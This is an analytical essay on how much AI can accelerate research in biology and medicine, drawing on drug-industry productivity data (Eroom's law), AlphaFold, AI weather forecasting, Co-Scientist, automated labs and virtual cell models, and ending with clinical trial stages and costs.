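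In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that growth will speed up only once machines do the vast majority of tasks, so the large gains will come late. Other economists, including Tom Davidson and colleagues (2025), put more weight on the possibility of explosive growth if AI automates both production and research. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. That seems right, but the two simulations suggest that the groups disagree at least as much about how quickly the weak links will disappear.

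MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula for research contrasts most sharply with Jones's because it in effect sets θ to zero. If thinking grows ten-million-fold and laboratories don't grow at all, their formula raises total research input about 79,000 times, before any allowance for duplication. With the same 70% weight on thinking and θ at −1, it rises 3.3 times. The choice of θ matters more than any plausible disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and the evidence favors a negative θ, at least for the first decade or so.

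Epoch AI raises a different doubt, about how much formal research contributes to growth. American labour productivity grew by 1.9% a year after 1988, and Epoch AI estimates that research spending accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of that. On those figures, multiplying research progress by 2.25 would raise productivity growth only to about 2.4% a year. Epoch AI expects most of AI's economic value to come from doing ordinary work across the economy. Its accounting probably understates research's contribution, because it counts the purchase of a better machine as investment even though somebody had to invent the machine. It also captures little of the value of medicine, where the main benefit is longer and healthier life.

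Some of the most optimistic estimates concern AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that, once AI does all the work of AI research, progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months if no other bottleneck appears. But AI research needs experiments too, and they use scarce computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily extra thinking could replace that computing power. It could do so easily in their main model, but hardly at all when they allowed for the growing size of the most advanced experiments. θ is this uncertain even in a field where everything happens on computers and companies record what they spend, so any single value for cell biology is little more than an educated guess.

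Even with θ fixed, the share of work that only people can do may keep shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research by assuming that each 1% improvement in AI technology reduces that share by a constant percentage. In mathematics and programming, AI models seem to have taken over more of the work in roughly this way as they have improved. In biology, the share can shrink quickly only while thinking tasks remain for AI to take over. After that, further reductions depend on robots and new ways of running experiments.

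## What happened when one part of research became cheap before

We can roughly check Jones's model against history, because some parts of research have already become thousands or even millions of times cheaper. In a few fields, people have measured what happened to the results.

### Cheaper tools, costlier drugs

The longest record comes from the drug industry. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues counted the new drugs approved in the United States for each billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, that the industry spent on research. The number halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because computer chips improved exponentially under Moore's law over much of the same period.

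The industry's tools improved enormously in those decades. Scannell and Bosley (2016) report in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that new methods of synthesis let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, that the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold after the mid-1990s, and that DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster after the 1970s. According to the US genome institute, the cost of reading a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022.

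Meanwhile, each new drug cost more to develop. Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* puts average research spending per new drug, including spending on failed drugs, at $2.17 billion by 2010. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, which covers only large companies, gives a lower figure of $1.19 billion for that year, rising to $2.67 billion by 2025. US consumer prices rose only about 50% over those 15 years.

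Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes. Every new drug has to improve on the good drugs that already exist, which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. Regulators grew more cautious, companies tended to add people and money without much restraint, and the industry overestimated how much basic biology and mass screening would help it choose drugs that work. In *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell later put more weight on cheap generic drugs, which made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. Companies can't easily compete with generics, so research has moved towards diseases that have resisted treatment for decades, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

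Most of these causes would have raised costs whatever happened to laboratory tools, so the decline described by Eroom's law might have been steeper without cheap sequencing. But very large savings in several steps at once did not offset the other pressures.

The decline stopped around 2010. Approvals had run at 20 to 30 a year and have since roughly doubled. Scannell notes, though, that the newer drugs tend to have fewer eligible patients, partly because more treat rare diseases. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials, found that efficiency had stabilised but that a lasting recovery "remains elusive", largely because so many drugs still fail in late trials. Deloitte's estimate of the return on research spending recovered from 1.2% in 2022 to 7.0% in 2025, but the 2025 figure would be 2.9% without the new obesity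 and diabetes drugs.

The industry also doesn't seem short of drug candidates. The number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*. *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, by the drug developer liangchang, reports that the chance that a drug entering human trials would be approved was about 10% in 2014 and closer to 8% in 2020.

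### Why a better test can beat a bigger search

Companies can't try every molecule in people, so they rank candidates with cheaper tests in cells, animals or computer models. A test's predictive validity is how well its results predict results in people, which Scannell and Bosley express as the correlation between candidates' test scores and their true performance in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means its scores are useless.

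In their model, test scores and true performance both follow bell curves. Suppose one candidate in a hundred would work in patients, and a company takes forward only the highest-scoring candidate. The table gives the approximate chance that this candidate works.

| Correlation between test and patients | 1,000 candidates tested | 10,000 tested | 1,000,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
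| 0.4 | 13% | 20% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 32% | 55% |

With a correlation of 0.4 and 1,000 candidates, the chance of success is 13%. Testing ten times as many candidates raises it to 20%, but a slightly better test, with a correlation of 0.5, raises it to 21% without any extra candidates. With a very poor test, even a thousandfold increase in testing barely helps, because the top candidate's score mostly reflects qualities that don't matter in patients.

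Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern across much of the range relevant to early drug research. They think most people in the field would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice but a tenfold increase in testing a major advance.

Poor tests do more damage when a company uses several in a row. In one of the paper's examples, a tenth of the candidates would work, and each of four tests selects the top tenth. If all the results correlate at 0.9, the company screens 22 candidates for every good one it finds, and 9% of those it selects are bad. If they correlate at 0.3, it screens about 739 for every good one, and 52% of its selections are bad. An extra test can make the selection worse if its results closely match those of an earlier test but only weakly predict what happens in patients.

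This suggests an explanation for Eroom's law. Tests in animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure predicted fairly well which drugs would help people, so companies found good drugs for those conditions and then had little reason to keep looking. Researchers kept using the tests that predicted poorly because the diseases they were meant to represent remained uncured. The recovery after 2010 fits this explanation, since much of it came from rare diseases and types of cancer with a clear genetic cause, which are easier to reproduce in a laboratory. It is still a hypothesis, because measuring predictive validity precisely would require testing many candidates in people, including many that seemed likely to fail.

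The model suggests that laboratory capacity may not be the only bottleneck if AI does more of the thinking. Much of what became cheap in drug research was laboratory work, done by screening robots and sequencing machines. More laboratories would add little if they ran the same uninformative tests. But AI that predicted patients' responses only slightly better than current tests do could help more than a tenfold increase in screening.

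Mahajan describes an attempt to do this in *AI After Drug Development*. He works for Noetik, a company that uses AI to predict which cancer patients will respond to a drug. About 95% of cancer drugs fail, and he would count a fall to 70% as success, which would mean six times as many successful drugs from the same number of attempts. Mahajan has a commercial interest in the approach, but he concedes it isn't obvious that any of this work has succeeded yet.

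Scannell doubted that AI would help much in the near term, because its training data come from the same poor tests. He also thinks companies invest too little in better tests. A company can patent a new molecule, but once an early trial shows that a new treatment approach works, competitors can copy it without having paid for the test that revealed it.

Cheaper tools may also lead companies to crowd around the same ideas. Liangchang counts more than 300 clinical programmes aimed at a single protein, CD19, and expects AI to increase such crowding, since investors prefer to try a new technology on a proven target. Liangchang also cites KRAS, a gene that scientists linked to human cancer in the early 1980s but could not target with drugs for about 40 years. The delay came after scientists had found the target, but part of it was a problem of molecular design, which AI might speed up.

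### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold 2 made one well-defined step in biology, predicting a protein's structure, almost effortless. Experimenters had worked out the structures of about 130,000 different proteins in roughly fifty years. From July 2021, they could download hundreds of thousands of predicted structures.

In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared proteins that already had an experimental structure with proteins whose first structure came from AlphaFold, which gained more from its release. After the release, research papers on the second group rose by 16 to 25% relative to the first, and by 35 to 40% in 2024 alone. Some of this work may otherwise have gone to the better-known proteins, so total research may not have grown by as much.

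They found no similar rise in early drug experiments, in which chemists test whether small molecules bind to a protein. These estimates are noisy and stop in 2024, and companies keep many such experiments private. Still, the likely explanation is that researchers need to know what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease before developing a drug against it, and they can't learn this from its shape alone. Studies of how the newly predicted proteins relate to disease did increase, so drug programmes may follow.

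The predictions also did not replace laboratory work on structures, which continued at almost the same rate. About one in ten of the amino acids (a protein's building blocks) that AlphaFold places with very high confidence are noticeably out of position. It also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes when a drug is attached. Laboratories have used the predictions to speed up their experiments. In X-ray crystallography, scientists work out a protein's structure from the pattern of X-rays it scatters, which is easier if they start with a similar structure. For proteins with no known relatives, the share of structures solved this way rose by 21 percentage points from just under half.

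Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared about 530,000 proteins according to how much of each one AlphaFold could predict with confidence. For a protein it could confidently predict in full, they estimate that the number of experimental structures increased by 41% overall, and by 64% if the protein already had one. The number of proteins solved for the first time didn't increase. Laboratories produced more structures of proteins changing shape or attached to other molecules, but fewer with entirely new folds. Mohnen and Gans warn that this could leave later AI systems with less varied data to learn from.

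Mohnen and Gans's 41% seems to conflict with the steady total that Hill and Stein found. But Mohnen and Gans measure the difference between well predicted and poorly predicted proteins, so both results could be right if laboratories moved effort from the poorly predicted proteins to the well predicted ones.

The most favourable results come from Innovation Growth Lab (2025), which studied 5 million publications, clinical articles and other records. Google DeepMind (2025) reports from this analysis that researchers using AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and that these were more likely to differ from known ones. Clinical articles were twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold as typical work in the field. Google DeepMind supported the study, although Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the method and the report. A bigger problem is that productive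 laboratories may simply have adopted AlphaFold sooner. Mohnen and Gans followed the same proteins before and after its release, so their finding about new folds is probably more reliable.

The gains in basic research are roughly what Jones's model would predict if one task that took a modest share of the budget became free. With θ at −1, progress rises by 20% if the task took about 9% of the budget, and by 40% if it took about 15%. Paper counts are a crude measure of progress, so this is a consistency check rather than an estimate of θ.

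### Another day of forecast each decade

Weather forecasting is a more encouraging case. Forecasters combine observations with an earlier forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. They then use the equations of physics to calculate how it will change, one short time step at a time. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet found in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015) that the range of useful forecasts had grown by about a day per decade over the previous forty years. A six-day forecast in 2015 was therefore about as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005.

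Mathematics and software contributed a great deal to this by providing better ways to solve the equations and to fit millions of scattered observations together. Forecasters also needed faster computers and new satellites. Computing power grew more than a millionfold over those four decades, but forecasts came to reach only about four days further ahead. Small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly, which makes each extra day harder to gain and probably limits detailed forecasts to about two weeks.

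With AI, the calculation itself now takes very little computing time. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model to predict the weather six hours ahead, using about four decades of past weather that European forecasters had reconstructed from observations with a physical model. GraphCast makes longer forecasts by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. In 2023 its developers reported that it beat the leading physical model on 90% of 1,380 measures and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one AI chip.

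Weather services now use such models every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model operationally in February 2025. It reported that the model was up to 20% better than its physical model on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The US weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a global AI model that needs 0.3% of the computing used by its conventional one. NOAA also introduced an AI system that produces many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and found that its forecasts stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than those of the older system. At the historical rate of improvement, a gain that size would have taken most of a decade. But the first version of NOAA's global AI model was worse at predicting the strength of tropical storms, and the agency kept its physical models running.

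These models still depend on the satellites, weather balloons and physical calculations that supply their starting conditions. They do one step with hundreds of times less computing, and forecasts have become moderately better. But better forecasts are useful immediately, for example to an airline or to a farmer deciding when to plant.

### What made weather different

AI weather models and AlphaFold both learned from decades of measurements. Nothing comparable exists for patients' responses to drugs. Mahajan says that trial organisers often take only one or two measurements from a tissue sample and may then discard it, and that companies are reluctant to share what they have.

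Forecasters can also check a prediction within days, while a drug developer may wait years for a result and may by then have made many other decisions that depended on it. For this reason, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that progress from AI will be "highly jagged", with fields whose results computers can check moving ahead of the rest.

The third difference is whether the step that became easy had been the limiting one. A weather forecast is a finished product, so a better calculation improves what people receive. A protein structure is nearly a finished product for some biologists, but for a drug company it is an early input. This difference may matter most, because AlphaFold had plenty of data and reliable checks, as the weather models did, yet it has not produced a detectable rise in early drug experiments. Three cases can't settle the question, though,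 and AlphaFold is only a few years old.

### Would doing the whole job be different?

Optimists can reply that each of these tools did a single step and left people to do the rest. Cheap sequencing produced large amounts of data that biologists still had to interpret, and biologists using AlphaFold still have to decide which proteins are worth studying. Amodei's "virtual biologist" would do all of this work, and in Jones's model the range of tasks AI can do matters more than its skill at any one of them.

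This argument is a good answer to the evidence from AlphaFold, which automated only one task. It is less convincing for drug research, where chemistry, screening and sequencing all became cheaper but the chance of success in trials did not improve. Doing all of the research also includes collecting facts that nobody has yet. Liangchang gives the example of GPR75, a gene with rare variants that seem to protect people from obesity. Regeneron, a drug company, had to sequence the genes of about 640,000 people to discover this, because only about four in 10,000 carry a protective variant. Reasoning about the existing literature probably would not have revealed it. Five years later, no drug based on the discovery had reached human trials. Hill and Stein also consider it uncertain when, or whether, "end-to-end" AI research will be feasible.

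Researchers could test the optimists' reply by giving AI-led and human-led teams the same laboratory budget and the same disease, then comparing how many of their drugs work in patients. Some AI-designed drugs have already entered trials. But if AI doubled the chance of approval from 8% to 16%, researchers would need about 250 drugs in each group to detect the difference reliably, and they might have to wait a decade for the results.

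A quicker test would be to have AI systems predict the results of trials already under way. Researchers could register the predictions and score them as the results arrive. They would have to exclude completed trials, because their outcomes might be in a model's training data. Deloitte regards failures in the last and largest stage of trials as the biggest cause of rising costs, so forecasts for that stage would be especially informative. If AI predicted those results much better than the companies' own experts, it would have improved the step that decades of cheaper chemistry and sequencing left largely unchanged.

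## Whether laboratory work in biology can be sped up or replaced

In biology, optimists such as Amodei and sceptics such as Blekhman disagree most about how much AI can speed up laboratory work. AI could let biologists run fewer experiments, run each one faster, or replace some of them with simulations. How much time this could save depends on which steps of an experiment take longest.

### One experiment, step by step

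Suppose a team wants to design a small protein that prevents liver scarring. It designs candidates on a computer, orders DNA that encodes them and uses the DNA to make the proteins. It then adds the proteins to laboratory-grown liver tissue, along with a substance that causes scarring, and measures the scarring about a week later. The team uses the results to design the next round of candidates.

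The table gives plausible times for one round. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) says that design has taken specialists weeks or months per target, and its models now do it in one or two days. The time for the tissue is based on an experiment in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025). The other times are rough and vary a lot between laboratories.

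| Step | Usual time | With the best tools | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the proteins | 21 days | 2 days | AI |
| Get the DNA | 10 days | 3 days | A DNA-making machine on site |
| Make the proteins | 7 days | 2 days | Robots and methods that don't need living cells |
| Expose the tissue to them | 8 days | 8 days | Nothing yet |
| Measure the scarring | 2 days | 1 day | Robots |
| Analyse the results | 5 days | 1 day | AI |
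| Total | 53 days | 17 days | |

AI alone would shorten the round from 53 days to 30, and all the tools together would make it about three times as fast. The tissue needs 13 days to grow before the test, but the team can start growing it early. The eight days of exposure are harder to avoid. Guan and colleagues took their first readings after four days, so a team could check the tissue sooner if early signs of scarring reliably predicted the later result.

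With these tools, four rounds would take about ten weeks instead of seven months. The proportion of time saved falls quickly as the biological wait gets longer. If the team had to test its proteins in mice for six months, the same tools would shorten a round only from about 225 days to 189.

### Choosing better experiments

A team that picks the right experiment first can skip the others. Google built Co-Scientist to help with this choice. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and several AI agents propose hypotheses and criticise one another's proposals. Another agent compares the hypotheses in a tournament of simulated debates, and the system then improves the winners and repeats the process (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*).

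Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, scarring that contributes to about a million deaths a year. He asked it about the epigenome, the chemical marks and packaging that help control which genes are active in a cell. Co-Scientist proposed blocking three types of protein, and Peltz chose two others from his own reading. Guan and colleagues, including Peltz, tested drugs against all five in organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets prevented scarring at doses that didn't harm the cells. The drug against its third target was toxic and had no benefit, and neither of the drugs against Peltz's targets worked.

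This result is encouraging, but the contest was very small. If exactly two of the five targets were going to work, three targets assigned to Co-Scientist at random would have included both 30% of the time. Peltz told PsyPost, for *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that his prompt specified both the research area and the use of his organoids, which narrowed the search a good deal. Google DeepMind (2026) also says that a handful of papers had already linked one of the successful drugs to liver fibrosis.

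The test was also easier than treating a patient. The researchers added each drug at the same time as the substance that causes scarring, so they showed that the drugs could prevent scars in a dish, but not that the drugs could remove existing ones. The researchers acknowledge that many fibrosis drugs looked promising in the laboratory and then failed in people.

Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rank answers from Co-Scientist and three ordinary AI models on 11 research problems. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, but it was only 2.36, where 1 is the top and random ranking would average 2.5. The ordinary models dated from around the start of 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

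### The superbug puzzle

Co-Scientist's best-known success concerns a puzzle about antibiotic resistance. Some pieces of DNA that move between bacteria build their own protein shells, but to enter a new cell they need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Each type of phage can infect only a few kinds of bacteria, yet the same pieces of DNA turn up in many species. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade finding out that the shells can attach to tails from different phages, which lets the DNA enter different bacteria.

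Penadés gave Co-Scientist the problem before his team had published this answer. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the one it ranked first matched the team's finding. The team had pondered the question for over ten years, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. The researchers chose the question because they already knew the answer. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) notes that validating a new hypothesis can take decades.

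Critics object that much of the answer had already been published. *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* reports that Co-Scientist had received the team's 2023 paper on the same family of DNA. That paper described how these pieces of DNA take phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés agrees that all the parts of the answer were public, though scattered.

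Critics are right that Co-Scientist's answer was not very original. It was a small extension of a paper the system had, and the system may have succeeded partly because it did not rely on an assumption that had misled the researchers. Such an answer could still be very useful, because the team had the same paper and took years to get past the assumption. An earlier hint might have prevented some failed experiments, though nobody has worked out how many of the ten years the team spent on the wrong idea. The team would still have needed to run the experiments that proved the answer.

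### Proteins that work more often

Anthropic's protein experiment of August 2026 is a larger and better controlled test. The task was to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how two Claude models researched each target, chose where on its surface the binder should attach, ran specialised design programs and returned 30 ranked designs. Anthropic's staff chose the targets and wrote a 16,000-word guide to the process, but took no part in the design decisions.

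Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California, made and tested the proteins without knowing which model had designed them or how it had ranked them. One of the 16 targets clumped together and gave no usable results. For the other 15 targets, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, compared with the 10 to 15% that Anthropic considers typical. The models produced at least one binder for 14 targets, but none of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein bound. Adaptyv Bio notes that success rates varied widely between targets.

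Of Claude's 90 designs for RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, 28 bound to it, compared with 9 of 245 in an earlier open competition. Adaptyv Bio tested Claude's best design alongside the competition's winner, and Claude's bound about 12 times as tightly. The comparison isn't controlled, because competition entrants had different budgets and included non-experts. On two of the six targets that had featured in competitions, Claude's success rate was no better than the entrants'.

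A higher success rate means fewer tests. If each design has an independent 27% chance of binding, a laboratory needs to test 10 designs for a 95% chance of finding at least one binder. If the chance is 12.5%, it needs to test 23. But laboratories test designs in parallel, so testing fewer saves money more than time. Specialised design programs had also reduced testing by much more before Claude used them. Early projects screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs, and more recent ones screened tens to hundreds.

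The computer models couldn't replace the tests either. Claude ranked designs partly by how confidently other programs predicted they would bind. The three least successful targets had typical scores of 0.68 to 0.70, only slightly below the 0.72 of two targets where many designs worked, so nobody could have spotted the failures from the scores alone. Anthropic says laboratory testing still takes weeks, and a tight binder is only the first step towards a drug.

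### Robots in the loop

In an automated lab, software chooses a batch of experiments and checks that the equipment can perform them. Robots then mix the ingredients, move the samples between machines and record the results. The software uses those results to choose the next batch. People still supply materials and fix faults, but this cycle can run overnight.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested such a loop on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of in living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that GPT-5 designed recipes for making a fluorescent protein, which Ginkgo's robots mixed in plates of 384 tiny wells. The robots usually left the mixtures for 20 hours, then measured how brightly they glowed. Over six months the lab tested 36,000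 recipes, and the lowest cost was $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698.

GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the fall in cost per gram. The cost fell because each litre of mixture cost about 23% less and produced 27% more protein. More than four-fifths of the saving per litre came from using less of two expensive ingredients, the DNA and the cell extract. But the robots added the same amounts of both to nearly every mixture, so GPT-5 doesn't seem to have chosen those amounts. It mainly found cheap combinations of the other ingredients that still produced plenty of protein. Ginkgo's staff also improved the DNA and the extract partway through, and gave GPT-5 a paper describing the previous record.

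Six rounds of 20-hour reactions could in principle take about a week, so the reactions account for little of the six months. Staff had to obtain new ingredients, fix inaccurate measurements and run hundreds of plates. The last three rounds took only two months. Much of the remaining delay in this kind of work therefore comes from organisation and equipment, which people can improve.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says its results cover one protein and one production system. When Ginkgo tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, a standard test showed clear production of only six.

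### When the robots misread the results

Faster experiments help only if somebody interprets the results correctly. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, uses robots to mix and bake powders into new materials, such as battery ingredients. In 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. The lab identified each product from the pattern of X-rays that the powder scattered.

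Outside chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had not discovered any new materials. They argued that in many cases it had probably made a known compound in which different atoms were randomly mixed, and misidentified it as a new one with the atoms in a regular order. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the paper received a correction after outsiders questioned whether the materials were new and how strong the data were.

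The A-Lab's robots did the physical work quickly, but what they had made was disputed. Better software could probably fix many such mistakes, since expert chemists found them in the same data, but it would have to be about as good as the experts at spotting doubtful results. The A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American, so an undetected error could also spread much faster.

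### What automation costs and what it can't do

Automated labs range widely in price. Scientific American describes a $47 million Ginkgo system at a US national laboratory, and a $1 million set-up that one engineer and one microbiologist use to study microbes from cows' stomachs. Smith and colleagues say that once a lab is running, materials cost more than staff. Doubling the number of experiments can therefore nearly double the running cost, even if robots and AI do all the work.

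Robots are best at tasks that involve small amounts of liquid in standard plates and a measurement that a machine can read. Recursion, a drug company in Utah, can run up to 2.2 million such experiments a week, using microscopes to photograph cells. Less uniform work is harder to automate. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop everything until a graduate student responds to an alert. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects humanoid robots to handle mice and slice tissue in the coming years, which implies that people still do most of this by hand. Google DeepMind, which is investing in automated labs, says that they suit only some fields.

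### Cells on a computer

A simulation could avoid the wait for cells. A virtual cell is a computer model that predicts how a cell will respond to a change. In most current versions, the user specifies a type of cell and an intervention, such as switching off a gene or adding a drug, and the model predicts how active thousands of genes will become. Developers train these models on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Guan and colleagues collected such measurements from more than 600,000 cells for their liver study alone.

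Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven deep-learning models of this kind in a 2025 paper, *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. In one test, they used data from leukaemia cells in which scientists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the results for the remaining pairs.

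The three researchers compared the models' predictions with simple addition. If increasing gene A raises the activity of a third gene by two units, and increasing gene B raises it by one, addition predicts a rise of three when both increase. None of the models did better. This is a serious weakness because addition assumes that the two genes don't affect each other's influence, and biologists want a virtual cell mainly for cases in which genes interact.

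Researchers also disagree about how to score these models. Later in 2025, Henry Miller and colleagues at Shift Bioscience, a company that develops such models, argued that common scoring methods barely distinguish a good prediction from an average one. When they used better calibrated scores, they found that some deep-learning models did beat simple baselines. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, ran a public contest that year to predict the effects of silencing genes in human stem cells. Some entrants found they could raise their scores by transforming their predictions in ways that had little to do with biology.

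These tests are about a year old, and newer models may well do better, particularly if automated labs supply far more data. But developers of virtual cells still lack the carefully checked data and the agreed measure of accuracy that AlphaFold had. Brad Ringeisen, who runs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, told Scientific American that he worries researchers will train AI on whatever data exist because improving the data costs more. Even an accurate virtual cell would predict only what happens inside one type of cell, and most diseases involve many types.

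### Discovery without scientists

Co-Scientist and the protein experiment both relied on people to choose the problem and decide what would count as success. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that this reliance isn't just a temporary shortcoming. They accept that AI is already a useful collaborator and that autonomous discovery is more realistic in mathematics. For autonomous discovery in the natural sciences, they think developers would have to change how they build and train AI, not simply make it larger.

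One of their reasons is that scientific papers leave out much of what scientists know. Papers rarely explain which chemicals vary between suppliers, which published methods need unofficial adjustments or which ideas several laboratories tried and dropped. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed reactions chose better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists did. Automated labs could help fill this gap because they record their failures. Most of the 36,000 recipes in the Ginkgo project were worse than the eventual winner, and all of those results are now available for training.

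Bisht and colleagues' other main worry is that AI systems produce ideas that are too similar. They asked 12 leading models from four providers to propose hypotheses in two scientific fields, and the answers converged on similar ideas. They suspect this is partly because training rewards answers people find familiar. This matters for Amodei's forecast, since a million copies of a model add much less than a million independent researchers if they all propose the same experiment. Developers might be able to correct this by training for variety, but finding out which of the unusual ideas were any good would take laboratory time.

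A commentary in Stuff, a technology publication, says more bluntly that AI clearly can't be trusted to do the whole of science alone. It cites invented references, misleading images and a rise in low-quality papers. These are good reasons to check AI's work, but they concern the scientific literature more than the laboratory. In Anthropic's experiment, outside companies measured whether each protein bound, so a convincing explanation could not make a bad design pass the test.

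### Trial and error on an industrial scale

Albergotti argues that biologists may not need to understand the body to make progress. He draws on the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed in 2019 that AI researchers had made the most progress when they stopped building their own knowledge into their systems and relied on more computing power. Albergotti thinks biology is learning the same lesson. He expects robots to run enormous numbers of experiments, AI to find patterns in the results, and treatments to follow even if nobody can explain why they work.

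This argument has some merit. Doctors have long used drugs that nobody understood, and the Ginkgo project found better recipes without a full theory of the reaction. Albergotti also says that a new generation of drugs from such large-scale searches is about to reach the market, though he doesn't name any.

However, the bitter lesson comes from tasks in which the computer could measure success directly. A chess program learns from the real rules and results of millions of games, whereas a robot that tests millions of drugs on cells learns only what works on those cells. A cell in a dish has no liver to break the drug down, no immune system to react to it and no blood supply to carry it to the right organ. In Scannell and Bosley's model, a much larger search barely helps if the test's predictive validity is very low.

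Ringeisen is frustrated that about 90% of attempts fail. He thinks researchers can either automate their work and run many more experiments with the same failure rate, or build a more accurate model of the disease. His institute prefers the second approach. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a company that develops AI for scientific reasoning, also doubts that running more experiments is enough. He says that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize were limited by intelligence, not by the number of experiments. He has a commercial reason to think so, but his view shows that not everyone who builds automated labs expects more experiments alone to succeed.

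The two approaches can support each other. For example, robots could grow organoids from hundreds of patients, and researchers could check which organoids respond to existing drugs as the patients did. These large-scale experiments would improve the test before researchers used it to look for drugs. In the meantime, industrial trial and error should work best where laboratory conditions closely match the conditions in which the product will be used. An enzyme for laundry detergent never has to work inside a body, and an antibacterial drug can at least be tested in the laboratory on the same bacteria that infect patients.

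## Getting from a drug design to a treated patient

A protein or chemical that works on laboratory tissue must still be tested in people, which takes far longer than a round of experiments in a dish. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026), the company's case for using AI in medicine, reports that these tests take a median of 8.3 years for an innovative drug and that only 7.9% of the drugs that enter them win approval. It also reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, now takes 9.9 months to review an application, down from 26.6 months in 1992.

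### From first dose to approval

Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. They find a molecule that acts on it, then test the molecule in animals to check that it isn't obviously dangerous. Trials in people follow in three phases. A Phase I trial gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase II involves perhaps a few hundred patients and provides the first good evidence of whether the drug works. In Phase III, hundreds or thousands of patients receive either the drug or a comparison treatment, often a placebo, and the company uses the results to apply for approval.

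| Stage | Average length | Share of drugs that pass | Drugs needed for one approval | Average cost per drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% | 12.7 | $25 million |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% | 6.6 | $59 million |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% | 1.9 | $255 million |
| Review | 1.3 years | 91% | 1.1 | Small by comparison |

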